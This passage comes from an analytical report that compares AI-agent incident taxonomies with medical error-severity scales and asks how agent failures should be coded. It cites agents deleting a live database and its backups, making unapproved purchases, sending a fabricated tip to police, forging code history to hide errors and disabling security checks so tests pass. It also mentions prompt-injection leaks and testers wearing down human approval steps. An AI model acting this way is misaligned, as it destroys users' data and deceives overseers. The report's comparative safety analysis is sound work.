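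The severity grades combined actual and potential harm. "Moderate", for example, covered both people who were injured and people who were nearly injured. A separate field recorded whether an event was a near miss, which in principle could distinguish the two. But coders marked that field "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear/unknown" for 44, so it is often unclear which kind of harm a grade describes.

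The second edition focused on whether AI harm had occurred. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four required elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, a direct link to a consequence of a system's behaviour, and the involvement of an AI system. CSET left the severity of harm for a later version. It also numbered the autonomy scale so that higher numbers mean less autonomy, with level 1 for a system that acts with no simultaneous human oversight and level 3 for one that only makes suggestions.

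Two CSET annotators classified every incident independently. The AIID page gives no agreement figure, but AIID posts individual annotators' labels, so readers could calculate one. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped before Operator's egg purchase and a coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker has since built on CSET's work with a severity scale from 1 to 5.

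In the cause taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a coder records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. News stories rarely contain much of this, so coders mark each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. They can also attach the passage that supports the label and explain their reasoning. On AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "distributional bias" is a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25, so an analyst can report only the known failures or include the potential ones.

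Separating evidence from expert inference in this way would be useful for agent incidents too, but GMF's categories fit them less well. The most common goals in the coded incidents are autonomous driving, face recognition and chatbots, and the most common known failure is "generalization failure", in which a system does badly on cases unlike its training data. A coder could file PocketOS under "unsafe exposure or access", but GMF has no field for whether the agent should have asked someone first.

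### AIAAIC and the OECD

The AIAAIC Repository covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project to study the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. It is now public, and had 2,249 records in June 2026. Its scope is wider than AIID's because it also accepts controversies. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

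The two databases overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records that had "agent" in the title, and found only six events in both. These records covered 30 different events, so a search of AIID alone would have found about half of them.

The OECD's monitor groups news stories into events, and it produced the machine-written PocketOS summary mentioned earlier. According to Kumar and colleagues, it covers hazards as well as incidents and generates entries for harm, severity, the people affected and the location. In their comparison, however, its main documented fields did not require information about how an agent failed, such as the tools it had or whether a safeguard worked. The OECD has also published definitions of "incident" and "hazard" and, in 2025, proposed a common framework for reporting incidents. A shared form would help with the problem hospitals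 had before the Common Formats.

### Microsoft's and OWASP's lists of possible failures

In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, started with failures from its internal tests, refined the list with other Microsoft teams, and then interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from older ones, such as bias, that matter more once a system can act.

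The June 2026 update, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, added seven categories after a year of tests on deployed agents:

- compromised plugins, tools or prompt templates
- hijacking of the agent's goal
- one agent claiming a false identity or permissions to another
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- misleading material planted early in a long session
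- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal design

All seven are attacks or give an attacker something useful. That suits a taxonomy Microsoft describes as a threat-modelling tool, but Operator bought the eggs without being attacked. In Microsoft's tests, testers got round human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure, for instance by wearing people down with requests. A coding form that records only whether an approval step existed would miss this failure.

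OWASP published its top ten for agents in December 2025. To apply it to real events, Kumar and colleagues had to decide what evidence each category needed. The table paraphrases their rules.

| OWASP category | Evidence needed to assign it |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's aims or actions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its permissions |
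| Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegated authority or inherited permissions |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or tampered plugin, package, model or update |
| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where nothing should have been executable |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects what the agent does later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes, alters or intercepts a message between agents |
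| Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope |

Even with these rules, the categories overlap. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed destructive changes. A coder could call this tool misuse, because the token permitted the deletion, or privilege abuse, because nobody had meant to give the agent that power. Kumar and colleagues allow several codes per record and assigned 964 codes to 451 records, so adding up the ten category totals would count the average record more than twice.

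### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' own registry has separate fields for facts that people often combine under a word like "incident". These are the main fields, with record counts for those whose categories are mutually exclusive.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent (380); nobody, because the AI was the target (69); a person who relied on the AI's output (36); nobody, because a tester only drew out a response (2) |
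| How did the event come to light? | An attack or attempted attack in the wild (110); a failure with no attacker (92); responsible disclosure of a vulnerability or threat (199); a research demonstration (86) |
| Was harm realised? | Yes, if a real party suffered a real consequence; otherwise no |
| How independent was the agent? | Assistant; copilot that needs approval; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous |

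Two events from mid-2025 show why these need separate fields. A Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything in it. The researchers called this a "real-world" exploit in their paper, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer and coded the harm as not realised. Conversely, the registry records realised harm for one research demonstration because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part.

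It is often debatable whether an agent acted or was only the target, as when an assistant automatically fetches a malicious file while answering a question. Under the registry's rule, the agent acted if it made the consequential request without a human choice in between. Kumar and colleagues still flagged 113 of the 487 records as borderline on this question. Adding such a flag to a form takes little effort and lets an analyst check whether a result holds without the doubtful cases.

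Coders rate autonomy by the most independent action the agent took in the event and ignore how the company advertises the agent. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous because it issued several destructive commands without approval but was working on a task a user had given it. A bot that chose and posted text in a continuous loop, with nobody checking, was fully autonomous.

Kumar and colleagues require each record to have a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. They list another 52 leads without a retrievable source separately and exclude them from their statistics. The rule resembles EMA's instruction to code only what can be read in the report. They acknowledge that a record that meets this rule proves that a source made a claim, but not that every detail is true. They rate 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on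 secondary reports, as medium-confidence.

If the sources don't mention a safeguard, the registry records "unknown" rather than "none". This is one of its strengths, and it also shows how little the public learns about safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources had no information on whether controls worked. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in every record, and there was too little information to analyse whether actions could be reversed or how much money was lost. A coder can't judge whether a permission check would have prevented a failure without knowing what the agent had permission to do.

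The registry also has no measure of coder agreement, because its second reviewer could see the first labels. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they coded them. Such a company has a commercial reason to look hardest for attacks, although the team also recorded 92 failures with no attacker.

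Those 92 records are useful for checking safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a test set for agents, and found that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases involved an attacker's instructions. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database during an ordinary task.

### Wang and colleagues' failure modes

Wang and colleagues classify what broke down between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They searched all 3,754 records in AIID and AIAAIC for agents, using the names of 98 products, the databases' "agentic" tags, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They kept 695 after excluding 135 that didn't concern a real, deployed agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem lay outside the interaction with people, such as disputes over training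 data.

To see what the search had missed, they screened a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out, and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the same share holds across all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is some reassurance that the taxonomy covers the missed incidents, but the counts are probably too low.

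The team revised its 12 failure modes more than 16 times before settling on definitions. An incident can have several modes. "High autonomy" means the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed.

| Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
| Unclear agent role: people don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
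| Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: they can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation: it goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **When something is wrong** | | |
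| Failure goes undetected: nobody notices before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: someone tries to take control and fails | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
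| Overextension of delegated authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on it emotionally or for their own judgement | 54 | 5 |

The eggs incident is a boundary violation. The PocketOS deletion is a case of no timely intervention, because the agent destroyed the database and its backups in about nine seconds. These modes come closer to suggesting a remedy than "financial loss" or "generalization failure" would. If nobody had time to intervene, a better stop button wouldn't have helped, but requiring approval before the deletion might have.

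Two members of the team independently coded 139 incidents, 20% of the collection. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. These values are "substantial" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, and are the best published evidence so far that people can code agent failures consistently. They are probably close to a best case, because the two coders had written the definitions together and argued over the hard examples. A newcomer with only the codebook might do worse. Autonomy also had only two levels, which makes agreement easier.

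The kappas for the rarer modes depend on very few incidents. A mode that occurs in 40 of 695 incidents would appear about eight times in a sample of 139. If each coder applied it eight times and they agreed on seven of those incidents, kappa would be 0.87, and if they agreed on six, it would be 0.73. After the test, the two coders divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most incidents were coded by only one person.

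Wang and colleagues also criticise AIID and AIAAIC for not recording the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether the outcome could be undone, and who was harmed. The last criticism is too harsh, because AIID has a field for harmed and nearly harmed parties. CSET's optional codes also cover autonomy for some older incidents. The other omissions are serious for agents, and a company could supply most of the missing information from its own logs.

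Adding an autonomy field would not be enough to make records comparable, because existing schemes would classify the same agent differently. For example, an agent might write a plan, wait for its user to approve it, and then carry it out. Wang and colleagues would code this as high autonomy. In the registry it would be a copilot that needs approval, the second-lowest of four levels. In CSET's second edition it would most likely be level 3, the least autonomous.

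### The US definition of a control incident

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most writers would put "AI". It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence with these features:

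- One or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The organisation running the agent had imposed those measures to define the task or to keep humans in oversight.

The agencies do not require harm to an outsider, so a coder could classify the fabricated murder tip without deciding whether it "reached" the Philadelphia police. The coder would need to decide whether the Claude model sent the tip without being instructed to and in breach of its limits. The agencies list unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example.

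A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. The test is loss of control over the agent, so an agent's escape from its restrictions is a full incident even if it does no damage. A hospital would call such an event a near miss because no harm resulted.

The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. If hidden text on a web page causes an agent to send out private data, the text counts as an instruction, and the leak is not primarily a control incident. The same applies to a model that someone deliberately built with a hidden trigger. The agencies reason that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's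 system without anyone directing it to.

The distinction between attacks and unprompted actions is useful for repairs, because filtering hostile text is a different job from stopping an agent that exceeds its task on its own. But it makes events harder to count, because investigators may not know for weeks whether there was an attacker, and an event could move in or out of the total when they find out. A coder would do better to record every unauthorised action and note in a separate field whether there was an attacker, as the registry does.

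The table shows how the same events might fare under different rules.

| Event | AIID | Agent Incident Registry | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a live database, uninstructed | Incident | Agent acted, no attacker, harm realised | Control incident |
| A permission check blocks the deletion | Probably left out | Agent acted, no attacker, harm not realised, if anyone discloses it | Probably a near-miss |
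| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak customers' data | Incident | Agent acted, attack in the wild, harm realised | Not primarily a control incident |
| Researchers demonstrate the same leak with their own data | Issue | Agent acted, research demonstration, harm not realised | Not primarily a control incident |

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up severity scores in advance but leave a common scoring method to future work. Until there is one, a "critical" control incident at one company may be a moderate one at another. NIST's November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and an update to NIST's cybersecurity response guidelines among the agency's next tasks.

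### Which fields are missing

The table compares the schemes on the fields that medical coders have found they need. The entries for AIAAIC and the OECD monitor are based on Kumar and colleagues' comparison of the documented fields.

| Scheme | Unit counted | Severity | Cause | Preventability | Near misses | Autonomy | Published coder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, basic record | Event | No | No | No | Yes, if something outside the system prevented harm | No, only a tag for agents | No |
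| CSET, first edition | AIID incident | Five grades | Three types | No | Yes | Three levels | No |
| CSET, second edition | AIID incident | No | Only whether the AI's behaviour led to the harm | No | Separates actual from possible harm | Three levels | No, despite two independent annotators |
| GMF | AIID incident | No | Technical failure, known or potential | No | No | No | No |
| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No | Not listed |
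| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Hazards | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft and OWASP | None; they list kinds of failure | No | Mechanism | No; Microsoft suggests safeguards | No | No | Not applicable |
| Agent Incident Registry | Event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | No, only whether harm was realised | Mechanism, trigger and who acted | No; safeguards mostly unknown | No separate code | Four levels | No |
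| Wang and colleagues | AIID or AIAAIC incident | No | Type of breakdown | No | Excluded | Two levels | Yes: 0.74 to 0.93 for modes, 0.95 for autonomy |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Occurrence | Left to future work | Only whether someone directed the action | No | Yes, for loss of control | No | No |

None of these schemes has a code for preventability, and only Wang and colleagues report figures on coder agreement. Only CSET's first edition and the OECD monitor have a severity entry, and CSET stopped using that edition after about 100 incidents. Several schemes can record near misses, but few near misses reach a public database. Of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, only five caused no realised harm, presumably because a company that stops its agent before it does harm has little reason to tell anyone.

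## How should severity be coded?

The NCC MERP index, the obvious model for an agent severity code, needs only one letter per error. That letter combines how far the error progressed, what staff had to do about it, how long any harm lasted and how serious it was, so the basis of the ranking changes from one category to the next.

| Step up the index | What separates the two categories |
|---|---|
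| A to B | An error occurred |
| B to C | It reached the patient |
| C to D | Staff had to monitor her or prevent harm |
| D to E | It harmed her temporarily, and she needed treatment |
| E to F | She needed a hospital stay, or a longer one |
| F to G | The harm was permanent |
| G to H | She needed an intervention to keep her alive |
| H to I | She died |

This produces some odd rankings. An overdose that stops a patient's heart belongs in category H even if staff revive her with no lasting damage, while an overdose that leaves a patient permanently deaf belongs in G, one step lower. A patient who survives a cardiac arrest with brain damage fits both categories, so choosing either one omits part of the harm. The categories are also broad. G covers every permanent harm from a small scar to kidney failure, and B covers any error that staff catch in time, whether the order was for twice the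 right dose or a hundred times.

The index has lasted because a single letter is convenient. Each error gets exactly one letter, so the totals for the nine categories add up to the number of errors. A hospital can chart the share of errors in category E or above each month, and a safety officer can read the worst reports first.

The step from category C to D is not the same size as the step from H to I, so if a hospital numbered the letters 1 to 9 and published an average, the figure would have no clear meaning. The circular diagram that NCC MERP adopted in 2001 can make the steps look equal, because it gives all nine categories slices of equal area. Until 2022 the slice for death was green and the one for "no error" was red. NCC MERP (2022) then changed the colours to follow severity.

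### How well coders agree on severity

The kappa of 0.61 mentioned earlier comes from a 2007 study by Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider, *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*. In the study, 101 users of MEDMARX, an American database of medication errors, completed a survey in which each coded 27 written scenarios. They were randomly assigned one of three aids: the index alone, a paper flow chart or a computer version of the flow chart. Which aid they used made no difference to agreement.

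In *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019) then reduced the nine categories to six by merging C with D, and E with F and H. Kappa rose to 0.74, so much of the disagreement had been about how much care a patient needed. However, the second merger put a patient who needed fluids in the same group as one whose heart stopped. The coders agreed more often partly because they no longer had to make this important distinction.

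Both kappas are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.41 to 0.81 for nine categories and 0.56 to 0.90 for six. The coders were volunteers working from prepared scenarios, which is easier than working from a patient's notes. In *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008), pharmacists and physicians used the index on 30 errors from real charts, and Gates and colleagues report that kappa was below 0.4. But *Reliability evaluation of the adapted National Coordinating Council Medication Error Reporting* (2007), by Snyder and colleagues, found that a version adapted for evaluating electronic prescribing systems was effective for coding severity, event type and preventability.

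Other scales have similar problems. Ten doctors, nurses, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians each, all from a teaching hospital in north-west England, graded nine medication errors on two occasions using the scale from England's national reporting system. Nurses and technicians gave higher grades (mean scores of 23.6 and 25) than doctors and pharmacists (both 19.4). Grades also varied widely within each profession, and between one person's first and second attempts. If a hospital moved its coding from pharmacists to nurses, its errors could appear more serious even if the errors themselves had not changed.

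Nurses have also agreed poorly when using the harm scale in the US Common Formats. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses who graded several error scenarios. In South Korea, *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for its duration. This matters for form design because the Korean nurses graded harm and duration separately and still agreed poorly on both.

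### Potassium errors in Finland

*Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of everyday coding with expert opinion. Potassium can be fatal if a patient receives too much too quickly. Staff in Finnish intensive care units reported 440 potassium incidents between 2007 and 2017, and head nurses graded the harm. The researchers chose 47 typical errors, which seven experts regraded on a modified NCC MERP scale. The table compares the nurses' grades with the experts' median grades, counted from the study's list of cases.

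| Nurses' grade | Experts: no harm | Experts: minor | Experts: moderate | Experts: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Minor | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Serious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Not known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 7 | 6 | 47 |

The nurses' and experts' grades matched for 25 of the 47 errors, and kappa was 0.34. The experts graded 13 errors higher than the nurses did and six lower, and the nurses had entered "not known" for the other three. Kurttila and colleagues conclude that potassium errors may be more serious than the reports suggest, because the experts gave most of them a higher grade, but their case list supports only the weaker claim that the experts gave a higher grade in most of the disagreements.

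Of the 44 errors that both sides graded, 19 received different grades, and 16 of those were only one grade apart. Ordinary kappa treats a one-grade difference as complete disagreement. It is 0.37 for the 44 errors, while a weighted version that gives partial credit for close grades is about 0.51.

The scales may also explain some of the disagreement. Five of the six errors that the experts graded lower had a median grade of "required monitoring or intervention to avoid harm", which the study counted as no harm. A head nurse whose staff had taken extra blood samples all night could reasonably have called that minor harm.

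The study's consensus figure overstates how much the experts agreed. It reports consensus on 42 of the 47 errors, but only after merging the grades into broad bands, so that permanent harm and death counted as the same answer. Even then, only four of the seven experts agreed on five of the 42 errors, which counted as consensus because the underlying scores were close together. Agreement between the experts and the nurses also seemed to depend on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.76 for omitted medicines and −0.12 for wrong concentrations, but there were only six cases of the first and 13 of the second.

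### Actual and potential severity

A scale of actual harm is little use for near misses. Whether a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose or corrects a harmless spelling mistake, the actual harm is zero. To know which error deserves attention, a hospital has to grade the harm each could have caused.

Many studies don't make clear whether they graded actual or potential harm. Gates and colleagues found that researchers often write only of "error severity" and have used the NCC MERP index, a scale for actual harm, to grade potential harm. A report of "12 severe errors" might mean 12 badly injured patients or 12 overdoses that somebody intercepted.

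An error's potential harm can differ greatly from the harm it actually causes. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, followed an Australian children's hospital as it replaced paper prescribing with software. During the main trial, pharmacists graded the potential harm of each prescribing error from 1 to 5. They graded 1,165 errors 3 or higher and considered 20 of those potentially fatal. The researchers excluded errors that had never reached a patient, and panels of clinicians then looked for actual harm from 368 errors. They found it for 40 errors, affecting 21 children. The harm was minor for eight children, moderate for twelve and serious for one.

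In the first 70 days after the switch, potentially harmful errors rose by 62% after statistical adjustment. Errors that actually harmed a child went from 1.45 to 1.55 per 1,000 orders, a difference that could easily be chance because there were only 40 such errors in the whole trial. An evaluation based on injuries alone would have missed the increase in potentially harmful errors.

The figures for actual harm were probably too low as well. Staff had noticed fewer than one in five of the errors, so they rarely did the tests that would have revealed harm. When the notes contained no evidence of harm, the panels generally assumed there had been none. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge this. They also describe the work as laborious. The panels met 12 times, and the process lasted from 2019 to 2021.

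The weakness of potential severity is that nobody observes it. The pharmacists in the trial reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity before they began work, and 1.0 a year later, so a small trained team can grade it consistently. But three people who learned the same rules together can also share a mistaken idea of what a drug does. The best check is to compare predicted harm with what happened to patients after similar errors.

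### What the HAMEC scale changed

Gates and colleagues report that a 2013 review found 40 different scales in 61 studies of prescribing errors, but only two had passed that check and had a kappa above 0.7. One was the NCC MERP index, for actual harm, although in Forrey's study its kappa reached 0.7 only after the merger. The other was Dean and Barber's ten-point scale for potential harm, which needs at least four reviewers per error to give a reliable average.

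Using that many reviewers takes a lot of work, and even smaller panels lead researchers to take shortcuts. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* used a 0-to-10 scale that needs three judges. To reduce the work, the researchers sorted 203 errors into 67 groups of similar cases, had the judges grade one error from each group, and copied the grades to the other 136 errors. This is reasonable for potential severity, which depends on what such an error tends to do, but it would make no sense for actual harm.

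Gates and colleagues responded to the confusion with a new scale, the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC). It has separate tables for potential and actual harm, with the same five levels in each.

| Level | Harm | Care needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 None | None | No change |
| 1 Minor | Minor and temporary | Perhaps monitoring |
| 2 Moderate | Minor and temporary | Monitoring, plus a small addition such as a blood test |
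| 3 Serious | Major but temporary, or minor but permanent | A high level of care, such as an antidote, and at least one extra day |
| 4 Severe | Life-threatening, fatal, or major and permanent | A high level of care, such as intensive care, and a substantially longer stay |

For potential harm, the coder assumes that nobody noticed the error and that it reached the patient. This rule is probably HAMEC's most useful feature, because it keeps the coder from giving an overdose a low grade just because a pharmacist caught it. The panel then grades the harm the error would do to patients in general or, if it knows enough about the specific patient, to that patient. The record needs to show which of these the panel graded, because fifty milligrams of amlodipine is more dangerous to a frail patient than to a healthy one.

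Gates and colleagues also left out the lists of example errors that older scales relied on. A 1987 scale graded more than ten times the right dose of a chemotherapy drug as "lethal". They argue that clinicians may disagree with an example's grade and so apply the scale inconsistently. This seems a reason to write better rules for using examples rather than to drop them, since coders can follow a ruling they disagree with, and without examples each coder has to decide alone what counts as "major" harm.

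HAMEC still combines harm, duration and care in a single rating, as the NCC MERP index does. Levels 1 and 2 describe the same harm and differ only in the response to it, a distinction coders have had trouble making before. Gates and colleagues said in 2019 that the scale still needed validation.

### Two scales for AI failures

Hospitals can rank injuries to a patient, with death as the most severe. Agents can waste money, destroy data, expose secrets and harm people who have never used them, and these harms have no natural order. The two most developed scales for AI failures handle this problem in opposite ways.

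The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* separates harm into 13 types, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. An automated coder grades each incident on all 13, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the types come from CSET's work, and the tracker added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can score on several types, so the totals for each type overlap.

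The lowest level of this scale is its weakest part. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the same code can mean that a loss was tiny, that there was none, or that journalists didn't ask about it. Westbrook's panels had the same difficulty when patient notes lacked detail. Adding a separate code for "unknown" would have taken little effort.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) instead gives each failure a single severity score from 1 to 5. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The study covers 547 failures of AI coding tools that users reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and log faults.

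| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | An agent deletes 3,000 lines of working code, or wastes $2,400 on cloud services |
| 4 High | Severe but recoverable with extensive manual work | An agent forges a history of code changes to hide its errors |
| 3 Medium | Silent degradation | An agent disables security code so that failing tests don't stop it |
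| 2 Low | Code that is harder to maintain | An agent rewrites code for no good reason |
| 1 Negligible | Trivial faults of style | None given |

Al Hasan and Biswas graded 150 failures as critical and 176 as high, together 60% of the total. These counts don't show how often coding agents fail badly, because people seldom report trivial faults, and Al Hasan and Biswas say their data can't support failure rates. Their annotators reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the lead researcher on two small sets of reports, but the paper gives no separate kappa for severity.

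The scale has the same fault as the NCC MERP index, since its basis changes from level to level. Levels 4 and 5 differ in whether anyone can undo the harm. The level 4 example is a form of deception, which could cause large or small damage. The level 3 example, disabled security code, may do no harm until an attacker finds it, so its grade partly reflects potential severity.

The study also mixes actual and potential harm elsewhere. One of its examples of lost functionality is an agent that planned to replace a working login system. In the report, the user calls the event a "near-disaster" and quotes the agent as writing that it *would have* broken the system.

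Recoverability alone is a poor basis for a severity scale. The $2,400 went on an oversized database and other services for a project that should have cost about $30, and the developer took six months to notice. That bill is painful for one person but minor for a large company. Yet a scale based on recoverability ranks it above any outage that engineers can repair, however many customers the outage affects. The PocketOS incident would have been a 5 on the day the company's database and backups vanished, and arguably a 4 two days later when the data came back.

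No public authority has settled the matter, since NIST, NSA and CISA left a common scoring method to future work.

### A single score, a profile or separate fields

A coding form for agents could use a single score, a profile that grades each type of harm, or separate fields for reach, harm and recoverability. Reach is how far the action got, the harm field records the type and amount of harm, and recoverability is whether anyone could undo the result. The table shows the same events coded in all three ways. The private-data case is the hypothetical one from Ezell and colleagues described earlier.

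| Event | Single score | Profile by type of harm | Separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs for $31.43 without asking | Low | Financial: low | Purchase completed; $31.43 spent; refund unknown |
| A permission check blocks the deletion of a live database | Lowest, unless the score covers potential harm | Lowest for every type | Blocked; no harm; nothing to recover |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups | High, then perhaps lower | Property: high | Reached the live system; 30-hour outage; data recovered after two days |
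| An agent sends a user's private information to a third party | Depends on how the coder weighs privacy against money | Privacy: high | Reached an outsider; one person's data; can't be recalled |

A single score helps people decide what to deal with first. A company with 400 open reports can't study a 13-part profile for each, and a manager needs a clear rule for which events justify waking people at night. But any single score weighs unlike harms against each other, usually without stating the weights. Someone has to decide how many leaked addresses are as bad as a day's outage. If the company running the agent decides, it may be inclined to give its own losses more weight than strangers' losses.

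A profile avoids that exchange rate and lets an analyst count privacy harms without also counting wasted money. It suits public databases, whose readers have different interests. But it doesn't show whether the PocketOS deletion was worse than the leak, and the coder has to make 13 judgements per event. Most of them will be "negligible", so high percentage agreement will be easy to reach and not very informative.

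Separate fields need less judgement than either, because each concerns one kind of fact. They would have separated most of what the NCC MERP letters combine. They also make records easier to correct. When PocketOS recovered its data, a coder could have changed the recoverability field without changing the entry for the 30-hour outage.

Unlike most harm in medicine, harm from agents can often be measured in natural units. A coder can record dollars spent, hours of downtime, files deleted or people whose data leaked, instead of choosing between "moderate" and "serious". The company can then use a published rule to calculate a single score from those amounts. It might define "critical" as any unrecoverable loss above $10,000 or any leak affecting more than 100 people. If it later raises the first threshold to $50,000, it can recalculate the old scores. No hospital can do this for an error coded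 as D before the index changed in 2001.

It seems best for coders to record the separate facts, including who bore each harm, and for software to calculate the score. A loss of $2,400 is more serious for a student than for a bank, so coders should also record whether the harmed party was an individual, a small business or a large organisation.

Potential severity needs its own field, or the blocked deletion in the table will look less serious than the eggs. HAMEC's rule works fairly well here. The coder can assume that the permission check was missing and that nobody noticed in time. The codebook must also say whether to assume that the backups worked. A deletion that might take an afternoon to repair with good backups might end a company without them, so two sensible coders could grade the same blocked command very differently.

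Separate fields won't guarantee agreement, as the Korean nurses showed. Logs should help, since they can record whether a command ran and how much an agent spent. Coders will still have to judge potential severity and harms that have no unit, such as distress or a damaged reputation. The medical studies give little reason to use a fine scale for those. Three or four levels are probably enough, as long as the most serious harms keep their own level.

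## How should cause be coded?

People use the word "cause" for at least four different facts about a failure. The table separates them for two events described earlier, the invented amlodipine overdose and the loss of PocketOS's database.

| Question | Amlodipine overdose | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? (type) | A dose ten times too high | An agent deleted a live database and its backups |
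| Where in the process? | Prescribing, then administration | While the agent was carrying out a task |
| Why? (contributing factors) | A colleague interrupted the doctor | The agent's access token allowed deletions |
| Did the event cause the harm? | Probably, since her blood pressure fell within hours | Yes, the data vanished when the command ran |

If a form offers "wrong dose", "prescribing" and "interruption" as alternatives in one menu, two coders who agree on every fact can give different answers, because all three can apply to the same error.

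*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) avoids this by separately coding who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of the work and the capability involved. Suppose an agent's request to an outside service fails. If the agent made up a wrong value in the request, the type is tool misuse and the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the service was down, the type is external tool failure and something outside the agent is responsible. Both failures have the same symptom and occur at the same stage, but different people have to fix them.

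### Did the event cause the harm?

A patient who gets a rash after taking a new medicine may be reacting to it or may have caught a virus. People who monitor medicines therefore grade how likely it is that the medicine caused the symptom. One widely used method is a ten-question scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. The table applies it to the amlodipine patient's low blood pressure.

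| Question | Yes | No | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after she took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when she stopped the drug or had an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
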